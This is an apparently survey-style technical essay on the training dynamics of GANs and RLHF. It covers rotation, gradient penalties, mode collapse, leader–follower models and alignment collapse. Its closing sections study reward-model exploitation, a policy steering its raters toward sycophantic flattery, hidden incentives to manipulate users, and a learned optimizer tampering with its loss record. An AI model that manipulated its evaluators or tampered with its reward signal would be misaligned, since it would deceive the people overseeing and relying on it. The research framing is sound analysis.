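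The training algorithm Adam gives each parameter its own changing step size, so even one network with one loss would usually fail the test if someone applied it to Adam's updates. The test makes sense only for the gradients before Adam rescales them.

The following results for the setups described earlier are calculations from the definitions, not published findings:

- **Policy with a frozen reward model and no critic.** One network descends one objective, so it passes.
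- **Policy with a critic used only as a baseline.** The critic doesn't change the policy's average gradient, but the policy changes what the critic has to predict. The influence runs one way, so the Jacobian isn't symmetric and no single function exists. One-way influence can't produce circling, however.
- **Actor that climbs the critic's estimate.** Each network changes the other's gradient, and nothing makes the two effects match. This is a game, and it may circle.
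- **Zero-sum GAN.** The cross-effects are equal and opposite, so it is a game wherever the two networks affect each other at all.

The test also settles the question about self-play with shared weights. Suppose a network plays a symmetric zero-sum game against itself and takes gradient steps to do better against its current copy. Its Jacobian is the sum of two parts. The first is how the gradient changes as the network's own play changes against a fixed opponent, and it is symmetric. The second is how the gradient changes as the opponent changes, and it is antisymmetric because one side's gain is the other's loss.

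In rock–paper–scissors, if the parameters are the probabilities of the three moves, only the antisymmetric part is left. A player that favours rock gets a gradient toward paper, and once it favours paper it gets one toward scissors. The updates all apply to one set of weights, but they don't descend any single objective.

Most real games fall between the two pure cases. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) describes GANs as having some directions in parameter space where the players don't interfere with each other and others where they are purely adversarial. This suggests asking how much of a game a setup is, instead of whether it is one. However, the split applies only to the Jacobian. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that one generally can't write a game as a potential game plus a Hamiltonian game, so one can't simply train on the cooperative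 part alone.

The full Jacobian J is also too large to write down. For two networks of 23 million parameters each, it would have about two quadrillion entries. But multiplying it by a vector takes only roughly as much computation as another gradient pass, so one could spot-check for symmetry by picking random directions u and v and comparing uᵀJv with vᵀJu, which are equal whenever J is symmetric.

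### Two players and the product xy

The simplest game that circles has one player who controls x and tries to lower xy, and another who controls y and tries to raise it. Its equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving alone. With a step size of 0.1 and both players moving at once, each step is

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding the two lines gives a new squared distance from the equilibrium of 1.01(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps, the players have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as when they started.

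The gradient is always tangent to the circle through the players' current position, so a straight step ends slightly outside that circle. Smaller steps reduce the error but don't remove it. Taking 1,000 steps of 0.01 covers the same amount of training and increases the distance from the centre by 5%. Only infinitely small steps would stay on the circle, but they would never reach the centre.

The result changes if the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x. The quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy then stays constant, and a pair that starts at x = 1 and y = 0 stays between 0.976 and 1.026 from the equilibrium, so it neither diverges nor converges. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that simultaneous steps diverge for any step size and shows that alternating steps remain bounded. It also shows that the average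 of all the positions visited converges to the equilibrium when the players alternate, but diverges when they move simultaneously.

Their other remedy is extrapolation. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses that gradient to move from the original position. On the xy game, this multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901 each step, so the players spiral inward.

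| Update rule | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps of 0.1, starting from x = 1 and y = 0 |
|---|---|
| Both move at once | 1.64 |
| Players alternate | Between 0.976 and 1.026 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 |

All three rows have the same players, the same losses and, by either test, the same number of agents or optimizers. Whether a game settles therefore depends partly on the update rule. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that people who train GANs mostly use alternating updates, although much of the theory concerns simultaneous ones.

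Balduzzi and colleagues use A, the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian, to correct the updates. Their method, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds a multiple of Aᵀ times the combined gradient to the combined gradient itself. In the xy game this extra term points directly away from the equilibrium, so descending it moves the players toward the equilibrium. In a potential game A is zero, so the method reduces to ordinary gradient descent.

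### The Dirac-GAN and the gradient penalty

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN small enough to solve by hand. The real data consist of a single number, 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, which it always outputs. The discriminator also has one parameter, the slope ψ, and gives a number x the score ψx. A higher score means that x is more likely to have come from the generator. They call this the Dirac-GAN because a Dirac distribution has all its probability at one point.

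Suppose θ starts above 0. The discriminator raises ψ, because this gives the generator's output a higher score, and the positive slope then pushes θ down toward 0. The slope grows for as long as θ is positive, so it is steepest when θ reaches the correct value, 0, and it pushes θ below 0. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, which takes time, and the same process repeats from the negative side. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant. With simultaneous finite steps it grows at every learning rate, and with alternating steps Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles.

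The trouble arises because nothing pushes the discriminator's slope to zero when the generator is correct. At θ = 0, real and generated outputs are identical, so the discriminator's loss is the same for every slope. Mescheder and colleagues argue that this also happens with photographs. Realistic images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, and a steep slope at right angles to the sheet does not increase the discriminator's loss. A generator that produces perfect images can then still receive a gradient that pushes it off the sheet.

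Their fix is to penalize the slope directly. They add to the discriminator's loss

(γ/2) × average squared gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input

where γ sets the strength. The version called R1 computes this on real data, and R2 computes it on generated data. For the Dirac-GAN both reduce to (γ/2)ψ².

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian show what the penalty does near the equilibrium. Their real part gives the rate at which the players approach (if it is negative) or move away (if positive), and their imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. For the standard GAN loss they are

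−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

Without a penalty, the eigenvalues are ±0.5i, and the motion is pure rotation. At γ = 0.6 they are −0.3 ± 0.4i, and the players spiral inward. At γ = 1 both are −0.5, and the rotation disappears. Stronger penalties also produce no rotation, but they slow the approach in one direction. At γ = 2 the eigenvalues are −0.13 and −1.87.

Mescheder and colleagues write that, near the equilibrium, the system at γ = 1 behaves like a normal optimization problem. It still fails the gradient-field test, because the penalty changes only the discriminator's effect on itself. The cross-effects have opposite signs, so no single function has a gradient that gives both players' updates. Two optimizers with opposed objectives can therefore converge as smoothly as one, and the number of optimizers doesn't predict instability.

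Mescheder and colleagues also prove that either penalty makes more general GANs converge, but only from a starting point near an equilibrium, and only if the generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly. In practice, R1 worked well beyond these conditions. It kept training stable on all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection and on 1024 × 1024 images of faces, where GANs without a penalty soon collapsed to a few kinds of output. A different penalty, which pushes the gradient's size toward 1 instead of 0, also worked well on real images, even though it doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN.

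Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, attribute GAN instability more to finite step sizes than to the game itself. They prove that infinitely small steps converge near a well-behaved Nash equilibrium unless some direction is purely rotational. They illustrate the effect of step size by adding slight damping to the xy game and taking 200 steps of 0.2. An exact solution would bring the players to about a seventh of their starting distance from the equilibrium, but ordinary simultaneous steps take them to about seven times that starting distance. A more accurate method, which computes the gradient twice per step, converged. On real image collections, accurate steps together with a penalty on the generator's gradient trained GANs to competitive quality without Adam.

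Qin and colleagues argue that the undamped xy game doesn't apply to neural GANs, because part of the discriminator's loss depends only on real data and provides some damping. In the Dirac-GAN this part is constant, because the only real data point is 0 and the discriminator always scores it 0. The disagreement is therefore about how much damping real data provide. If they provide very little, as Mescheder and colleagues expect for images, training needs impractically small steps even when the game converges in principle.

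### Rotation in trained GANs

Toy games don't show how much full-sized GANs rotate. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured this rotation on numbers drawn from two bell curves, handwritten digits, and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained each GAN with two common losses, then drew a straight line through parameter space from the start of training to the best point found, and measured the angle between this line and the combined gradient at many places along it. The gradient lies along the line near a point that simply attracts, reversing direction past that point, but turns sideways to the line near a point that the players circle.

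Every combination of data and loss produced rotation, usually mixed with attraction. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the end point had large imaginary parts, which also indicates rotation. They clustered closer to pure rotation with the standard loss than with the loss that included a gradient penalty, which fits the Dirac-GAN analysis.

Berard and colleagues then checked whether the end points were Nash equilibria, which would require the generator to be at a minimum of its own loss with the discriminator held fixed. They computed the largest curvatures of each player's loss and found that the generator was always at a saddle rather than a minimum, where its loss rose in some directions and fell in others. On the photographs with the standard loss, the discriminator was at a saddle too. Most of these points were still stable, and the samples were good by the usual measures.

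A saddle point of the generator's loss can be stable because the discriminator keeps learning. When the generator starts to move in a direction that lowers its loss, the discriminator adjusts, and moving further in that direction raises the loss instead. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a spinning saddle, which would roll off if the saddle were still but stays at the centre if the saddle spins fast enough. If the discriminator stopped learning, the generator could move off the saddle point and lower its loss.

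This kind of stability may be lost when the players' learning rates change. For games with a single parameter per player, *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that a Nash equilibrium that is stable for one ratio of learning rates is stable for all ratios. In the same games, any stable point that isn't a Nash equilibrium becomes unstable at some ratio. The GANs that Berard and colleagues trained had far more parameters, so it is unknown whether the same holds for them. Their networks were also small by present standards.

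Gradient descent can also leave a Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues describe two players who both want to lower xy. The point x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by moving alone. But both gain if one moves up and the other down, and almost any small disturbance makes gradient descent leave the point. This is good for cooperating networks, because a method that always converged to Nash equilibria would get stuck there. A Nash equilibrium is therefore a poor description of where training ends, both for GANs and for networks with a common goal.

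### Mode collapse

The other well-known failure of GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator produces a few kinds of output convincingly and never produces the rest. For example, a digit generator might draw only ones and sevens. Researchers have offered several explanations.

Arjovsky and Bottou argued that the problem begins when real and generated images barely overlap. The usual measures of distance between the two distributions then reach their maximum and stay there, so the generator gets no useful gradient. This was the prevalent account when *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues, 2017) objected that it assumes an optimal discriminator at every step, whereas actual training updates the discriminator only a step or so at a time.

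They proposed instead that the players converge to bad local equilibria, where neither can do better by changing slightly. In experiments on digits with very small networks, the discriminator's gradients near real images became steep around the time of a collapse, and penalizing steep gradients made training more stable. This supports a link between steep gradients and collapse, but it doesn't establish that a local equilibrium was the cause.

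A GAN's generator may also fail to cover all the clusters in its data because rotation keeps training from settling. Letcher and colleagues trained a GAN on points from 16 separate clusters. It failed completely with ordinary simultaneous steps but soon converged with their correction for rotation.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that instability and mode collapse are separate problems. It starts from a fourth explanation, which Sun and colleagues proposed earlier. The standard loss trains the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones. If one boundary separates them all, the generator can reduce its loss by moving every sample just across the nearest part of that boundary. Sun and colleagues showed that this creates a vast number of bad local minima.

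A relativistic loss avoids these minima by comparing each generated image with a real one. It depends on the difference between their scores, just as InstructGPT's reward-model loss depends on the difference between the scores of two answers. Each real image then has its own decision boundary, and the generator can't satisfy all of them by producing images clustered in one place.

Huang and colleagues tested both losses on images of three stacked digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. They used a separate classifier to count how many combinations the generator produced.

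| Loss | Penalty on real images only (R1) | Penalty on real and generated images (R1 and R2) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Diverged | 693 combinations |
| Relativistic | Diverged | All 1,000 |

The standard loss with both penalties trained stably but still missed about three in ten combinations, so stable training doesn't prevent mode collapse. Rotation therefore can't be the whole explanation of mode collapse, at least on this task. The relativistic loss with R1 alone diverged, so a loss without bad minima doesn't guarantee stability.

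The left column also shows the limits of a local convergence proof. R1 is enough for convergence near an equilibrium, but training doesn't begin there. Early on, a strong discriminator can have a gentle slope on real images and an extremely steep one on generated images, which R1 doesn't penalize. Varying the strength of R1 from 0.1 to 100 didn't help.

With this loss, Huang and colleagues removed the many tricks that earlier GANs had accumulated and replaced the old network design with a modern one, producing R3GAN. They evaluated it by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On faces at 256 × 256, R3GAN scored 2.75, against 3.78 for the widely used StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, it scored 2.09 with one pass through its network per image, while the diffusion model EDM scored 2.23 with 79 passes. R3GAN's images were about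 as varied as those of diffusion models or slightly less so. Huang and colleagues hadn't tried it on ImageNet at higher resolution or on large-scale generation from text.

Others have since adopted the recipe. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it for its stability in generating embryo images from limited data. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses the same loss and penalties to train a GAN baseline in reinforcement learning. There the "real" samples come from the model's own current estimate, so the target changes during training along with the two players. The paper reduces the penalty tenfold over the run.

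### Three players

Training setups often have more than two learning components, and little of the two-player theory carries over to them. A two-player zero-sum game means direct conflict, but Letcher and colleagues point out that the term "zero-sum" loses its meaning with more players, because adding a player who takes no actions and whose loss is minus the sum of the others' losses makes any game zero-sum.

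Christofferson and Yanez (2022), in *Three-Player Game Training Dynamics*, extended the xy game to three numbers. One player tries to raise the numbers' product, and the other two try to lower it. In most cases the players settled at a point that was optimal for two of them but not the third, rather than at the Nash equilibrium. The order of updates also mattered, since the three could reach the Nash equilibrium when the player raising the product always moved first.

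The two players lowering the product share a loss, so if the other player were frozen, they would count as one optimizer under the gradient-field test. Three networks can therefore form two sides, and the grouping depends on which networks are learning. Each player here is a single number following a gradient, and no signal passes between them, even when an outcome that favours two over the third may look like a coalition.

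Earlier three-network GANs are simpler than they appear. Christofferson and Yanez examined two that added a classifier to the usual generator and discriminator. They found that in each design, two of the three networks never interacted directly, so it was effectively a pair of two-player games with one player in common. The simplified version of each design behaved much like the ordinary xy game. An RLHF run with a policy, a critic and a co-trained reward model can have the same structure. The critic and the reward model don't compete with each other, but both change as the policy does.

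### Instability and exploitation

Circling is a different failure from exploitation, which requires a gap between the judge's score and the true objective. The Dirac-GAN has no such gap at its equilibrium. Its generator passes through the correct value twice in every circuit and gets no lasting improvement in its score by moving past it. If the run stops at an arbitrary time, the generator is unreliable, but it has not learned to exploit errors in the judge's score.

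A policy can exploit a reward model even when training is stable. A policy that trains against a frozen reward model without a critic passes the gradient-field test, but it can still converge smoothly to answers that the reward model scores too highly. A steady training curve is therefore not evidence that the policy does what its designers intended.

Mode collapse is closer to exploitation. A generator that moves all its samples just past a single boundary scores well with the discriminator but doesn't reproduce the whole range of the data, as its designers wanted. This happens because the standard loss scores each image without accounting for what is missing. Huang and colleagues stabilized training by penalizing the discriminator's slope, but to recover the missing combinations they had to change what the discriminator evaluates.

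The saddles that Berard and colleagues found matter for the choice between frozen and co-trained judges. A generator at such a point produces good images partly because the discriminator would respond if the generator moved. If the discriminator were frozen while the generator kept training, the generator could lower its loss by moving in a direction that the discriminator's responses had been blocking. Berard and colleagues didn't run this experiment, so their work doesn't show whether the images would get worse. But a good result from co-training is not evidence that the final judge would be safe to optimize against by itself.

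Progress is also harder to measure when the discriminator or reward model keeps learning. Letcher and colleagues note that the losses of a GAN's two networks are poor measures of image quality, since each loss depends on how good the other network has become. A generator's loss can rise while its images improve, if the discriminator improves faster. The same problem arises when a policy and its reward model train together, because a falling reward could mean that the answers are getting worse or that the reward model is scoring more strictly. Engineers need a measure that stays fixed during the run and that neither network trains on.

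## Leader–follower models of the policy and its reward model

In the games of the previous section, each player updates in response to the other's current strategy, without anticipating how the other will react. In a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice first, knowing that the follower will respond optimally to it. Committing first can be an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight wins, because the other driver's best response is then to swerve.

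Several research groups have modelled RLHF as a leader–follower game, but they disagree about whether the reward model or the policy leads. Each order fits a different kind of pipeline and implies a different explanation of exploitation.

### Who leads

If the designers fix a reward model and then train the policy against it, the reward side is the leader and the policy is the follower. InstructGPT was trained this way. A policy that exploits the reward model is then responding as a follower should, and the mistake is in the reward model the designers committed to.

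A leader who foresees the response may do best with a reward model that misstates what people want. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give an example in which a base model answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best response to a reward r has a simple form:

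probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp( r(y)/β )

With β = 1 and the user's true values as rewards, the trained policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, and the user gets 1.23 on average. If the designers instead set the rewards to 0 and 3, the policy gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the user's average rises to 1.69. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward model with scores between 0 and a bound B gives B to every answer whose value is above a certain threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The bound limits how far the policy can move from the base model, which curbs reward hacking. The method assumes that the designers already have a good estimate of the user's values, so it doesn't correct a reward model that is wrong about them.

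The policy leads if its answers become the reward model's next training data. In iterative RLHF, people compare answers from the current policy, engineers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and the policy trains against the new version. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2022 assistant, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini as examples. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two earlier methods, STA-RLHF and SPAC, that also make the policy the leader. When the policy leads, exploitation of the reward model results from training the policy without accounting for how its answers will change the reward model.

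In some leader–follower methods, both players are policies, rather than a policy and a reward model. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains one policy to write an answer and another to read it and write a better one.

### How update speed decides the game

The same two networks can play different games depending on how fast each one learns.

| Training schedule | Closest model |
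|---|---|
| The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains to the end | Designers lead, policy follows |
| The reward model refits almost completely after each small policy update | Policy leads, reward model follows |
| Both learn at once, at similar speeds | Simultaneous game |
| Each trains almost to convergence in turn | Alternating best responses, with the same resting points as the simultaneous game |

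Gauthier and colleagues' model assumes the schedule in the second row. In the robot and Atari runs of 2017, the policy and the reward model learned in parallel, which is closer to the third row. A pipeline with a few large rounds of retraining is closer to the last row.

An ordinary gradient step treats the other player as fixed, so learning slowly doesn't by itself make a player a leader. Zero-sum games are an exception, because the leader's payoff is the follower's with the sign reversed. Once the follower has fully responded, small changes to its parameters no longer affect its own payoff, so they don't affect the leader's either, and the leader can ignore them. In Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm, one policy raises an objective and the other lowers it, so both can use ordinary gradient steps at different speeds.

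The gap in speed can be small in practice. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the leader and follower both start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and the follower's learning rate is only 2.5 times the leader's. A ratio that low doesn't guarantee that the follower has caught up before the leader moves again.

A policy is trained to get a high score and its reward model to give an accurate one, so the game between them isn't zero-sum. The policy's ordinary gradient therefore omits how a change in the policy affects its score through the reward model's response, even when the reward model has fully adapted to the current policy.

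### The steering term

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. The policy's objective J(θ, φ) is its average score minus the KL penalty. The reward model's loss L(θ, φ) is its average error on the policy's answers. To keep the algebra simple, Gauthier and colleagues first suppose that each answer has a true value U and that the loss on it is ½(r − U)².

For any policy θ, the follower picks the φ that minimizes L. Call this φ\*(θ). The leader's real objective is then

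F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ))

The policy's parameters enter twice, once directly and once through the reward model they give rise to. The chain rule gives one term for each:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which PPO estimates. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term the parameter-steering gradient. It is the product of how much the policy's score depends on the reward model's parameters and how much a change in the policy would change those parameters.

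To find dφ\*/dθ, note that the gradient of L with respect to φ is zero at the reward model's optimum and has to stay zero as θ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

dφ\*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of L with respect to φ.

The steering term is easier to interpret answer by answer. Define the influence of an answer, I(x, y), as −H⁻¹ times the gradient of the reward model's loss on that answer. This is the direction in which φ\* would move if the answer counted slightly more in the training data. Let g be the average gradient, with respect to φ, of the scores of the policy's answers. Gauthier and colleagues prove that following the full gradient amounts to an ordinary policy update on the effective reward

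r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

The policy's reward for an answer is the answer's score plus a bonus, which is positive if training the reward model on that answer would raise the policy's scores overall.

In an extreme case, the bonus supplies the whole training signal. Suppose the reward model gives every answer the same score φ. The best-fitting φ is the average true value of the policy's answers. The usual policy gradient is zero, because no answer scores higher than any other. But g = 1 and the influence of an answer is U − φ, so its effective reward is φ + (U − φ) = U. A policy that followed the full gradient would therefore train on the true values.

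The same reasoning extends to better reward models, although this is a calculation from the definitions and not one of Gauthier and colleagues' theorems. If a reward model includes an adjustable constant and minimizes squared error without regularization, its errors on the policy's own answers average to zero, so F(θ) is exactly the average true value of those answers minus the KL penalty. This result requires correct labels, and it doesn't hold exactly for preference comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores.

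This matters for counting the agents in the run. The causal analysis suggested that RLHF with a co-trained reward model can be described as one agent that maximizes human approval, as long as the reward model stays up to date with the policy. Under the conditions just given, that description fits a policy that follows the full gradient. An ordinary policy can fall short of it even when the reward model is fully up to date, because the best-fitting reward model may still fit poorly. Ordinary iterative RLHF settles at the same points as the simultaneous game, which are generally not the leader's optimum.

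### Alignment collapse and the correction

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of ordinary iterative RLHF to reach the leader–follower equilibrium. This happens because the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors. Their appendix gives a slightly different account, in which each score is the true value plus an error. The policy's gradient can't separate the two, so the policy moves toward answers the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved to other answers on which the reward model has little data. This second account is more plausible when the labels are accurate, since retraining on an overrated answer should then lower its score.

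Exploitation here can look stable, as it can with a frozen reward model. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a linear reward model paired with a policy that responds exactly in every round. The policy's output stays on the line set by the reward model's initial weights, moves steadily past the best point on that line, and settles further out.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to the policy's objective. The exact term needs H⁻¹, which is impractical to compute for a large network, so they make three simplifications. They treat H as the identity matrix, replace the average gradient g with the gradient of the answer's own score, and use the reward model's current parameters instead of its best response. With squared error, the result is

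corrected score = r − γ(r − U)‖∇r‖²

where γ is the strength of the correction and ‖∇r‖² is the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to φ. Take two responses, with γ and ‖∇r‖² both equal to 1:

| Response | Reward model's score | True value | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The uncorrected policy picks A and the corrected one picks B. Any γ above ⅓ would give the same choice.

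At these settings the corrected score is the true value, which shows that this "relaxed" correction requires knowing U. A designer who could look up U for every answer would not need a reward model.

Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a second version that uses only the reward model's recent history. Its "lookahead" correction is the change in an answer's score at the last retraining. The idea is that a score that has just fallen was probably too high and may still be. If that retraining lowered A's score from 6 to 5 and left B's at 4, the corrections are −1 and 0. With γ = 2, A's corrected score is 3 and B's is 4, so the policy again picks B. Both versions also have forms for preference comparisons, which replace r − U with the reward model's overconfidence in one answer over another.

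### The experiments

The first main test of the relaxed correction was a simulation with a known true value. The policy outputs ten numbers, and the true value peaks narrowly at 10 when the first two numbers are 2.5 and the rest are 0. The reward model is a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and then the reward model trains on the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. Ordinary iterative RLHF moved toward the peak, then drifted away. The corrected policy converged close to the peak, and the result held across five random seeds.

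Gauthier and colleagues then left the policy uncorrected and varied the reward model. With 256 units in each hidden layer, the collapse largely disappeared. With the small network, ordinary RLHF could also approach the peak if every past sample was kept, but enlarging the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

The formula shows why the reward model's capacity matters. If the reward model correctly scores every answer the policy writes, the gradient of its loss on each one is zero, and so are the influences and the steering term. Ignoring the steering term does harm only when the reward model is wrong about the policy's current answers, either because it can't represent their values or because it has forgotten old data. A larger reward model or a fuller dataset may therefore help as much as accounting for the steering term, and be simpler.

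The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, as the policy. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human judgement, and the reward model was a smaller network with only its last layer trained. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens, the program picked the one with the highest score (corrected or not), and the policy was trained to imitate it. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

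| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction vs. standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction vs. standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed vs. lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The relaxed correction could query the simulated preference source when picking an answer, which no real pipeline could do for every candidate. The lookahead correction is the practical one, but the evidence for it is weak. Nearly half of its comparisons were ties, its one-sided p-value was 0.029 (0.057 in a two-sided test), and all the training runs used a single random seed.

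Another doubt concerns the stand-in for human preferences, which scored an answer by the probability the frozen Llama model assigned to its words. The policy began as that same model, so the relaxed correction favoured answers that were likely under the starting model, much as a KL penalty does. Part of its advantage may come from staying close to the starting model rather than from foresight. The reported comparisons don't include the starting model, so they can't test this.

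Some of the wins may also be due to caution. The policy with the relaxed correction declined to say what share of the brain people use, and it failed to name the United Arab Emirates from an easy description. Qwen3.5-9B was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods, so declining to answer could win a comparison. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 moments in the ten-dimensional simulation, and the loss curved downward in at least one direction every time. The relaxed correction still pointed almost the same way as the version with H⁻¹, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. This agreement offers limited reassurance,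 because the formula with H⁻¹ no longer describes a best response when the loss curves downward.

Training only the reward model's last layer avoided much of this problem in the language-model experiment, because the loss is then convex. It also kept the reward model's capacity low, and low capacity made collapse likely in the simulation. A reward model trained in all its layers would have a non-convex loss and higher capacity. Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The whole pipeline took about ten hours, with the training done on a laptop.

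### Whether foresight invites manipulation

FPO makes the policy's training depend on how its answers will change its reward model. Other researchers have wanted to prevent that. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system that recommends articles and aims to predict which ones users will click. The system can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learning algorithm wouldn't act on it, and "revealed" if the algorithm would. Krueger et al. want the incentive to change users to stay hidden, and they note that the same problem arises with human feedback. They also mention the related worry of reward tampering, where a system interferes with the signal meant to evaluate it.

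Demski (2019) makes a similar case for ignoring some of one's own influence in *Partial Agency*. A player at a Nash equilibrium optimizes the direct effect of its actions but ignores how others react to its strategy, much as a program can stop a gradient from flowing along one path. Supervised learning likewise ignores any effect that a model's answers have on its later training data. Demski thinks this is desirable because predictions should be made to fit the world, rather than the world being changed to fit them.

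Demski also explains why ordinary training tends not to produce such manipulation. Suppose part of a network gives a slightly worse answer now in a way that makes a later example easier. When the later example arrives, training strengthens every part that answers it well, including parts that did nothing to make it easier. The part that gave the worse answer gets no extra strengthening for having helped, and it tends to lose influence to the others.

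On this view, the missing steering term makes training safer, while Gauthier and colleagues argue that it causes collapse. The two positions are compatible because a policy can influence its reward model either by changing which answers people label or by changing the labels they give to the same answers. Gauthier and colleagues' derivation includes only the first kind of influence, since the true value U of an answer never depends on the policy. With accurate labels and the squared-error conditions above, the policy can then gain from retraining only by writing better answers.

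The second route reverses the conclusion, as an invented example shows. A policy writes either frank or flattering answers. People rate frank answers 4 and flattering answers 2 + 3p, where p is the share of flattery in what they have been reading. The rating for flattery rises with p because people get used to it. The reward model always matches these ratings.

Suppose the share of flattering answers, p, starts at 0.5. Flattering answers then rate 2 + 3p = 3.5 and frank ones rate 4, so an ordinary policy shifts toward frank answers until p reaches 0 and the average rating is 4. A policy that also accounts for its effect on the raters maximizes the average rating, 4(1 − p) + p(2 + 3p), which increases with p at p = 0.5. It therefore shifts toward flattery until p reaches 1 and the average rating is 5. The ordinary policy ends at pure flattery only if p starts above ⅔, while the policy that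 accounts for its effect on the raters does so whenever p starts above ⅓.

The steering term, as Gauthier and colleagues derive it, would do no harm here, because the reward model is accurate and the term is therefore zero. The lookahead correction is less safe, because a score can rise either when retraining fixes an error or when people have changed their minds. Suppose the share of flattery has just grown from 0.4 to 0.5, and its score has risen from 3.2 to 3.5. With γ = 2, the correction adds 0.6, so flattery scores 4.1, more than a frank answer scores. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because their stand-in for human judgement never changed. They do acknowledge the general danger, describing sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model into overrating such answers.

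But leaving out the steering term doesn't guarantee that the incentive stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by ½ and raises its reward in the next round by 1. The learners' algorithm optimized only the current reward, so they should always have defected, and on their own they nearly always did.

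Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated. The reward was the same, but the selection step favoured learners that benefited from their own earlier cooperation. In a simulated news recommender, the same method produced more accurate predictions and larger changes in users' interests. An engineer who trains several policies through rounds of RLHF and keeps the highest-scoring ones applies a similar kind of selection.

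The proposed fix, context swapping, rotates the learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. It reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender. The equivalent in RLHF would be to train each policy against a reward model retrained on a different policy's answers.

A trained network might also pursue influence that its training algorithm ignored. In the comments on Demski's post, Wei Dai argued that supervised learning could produce a learned optimizer that aims for a low recorded loss, and that a sufficiently capable one might tamper with the computer storing that record. Demski agreed that a short-sighted training signal doesn't rule this out.

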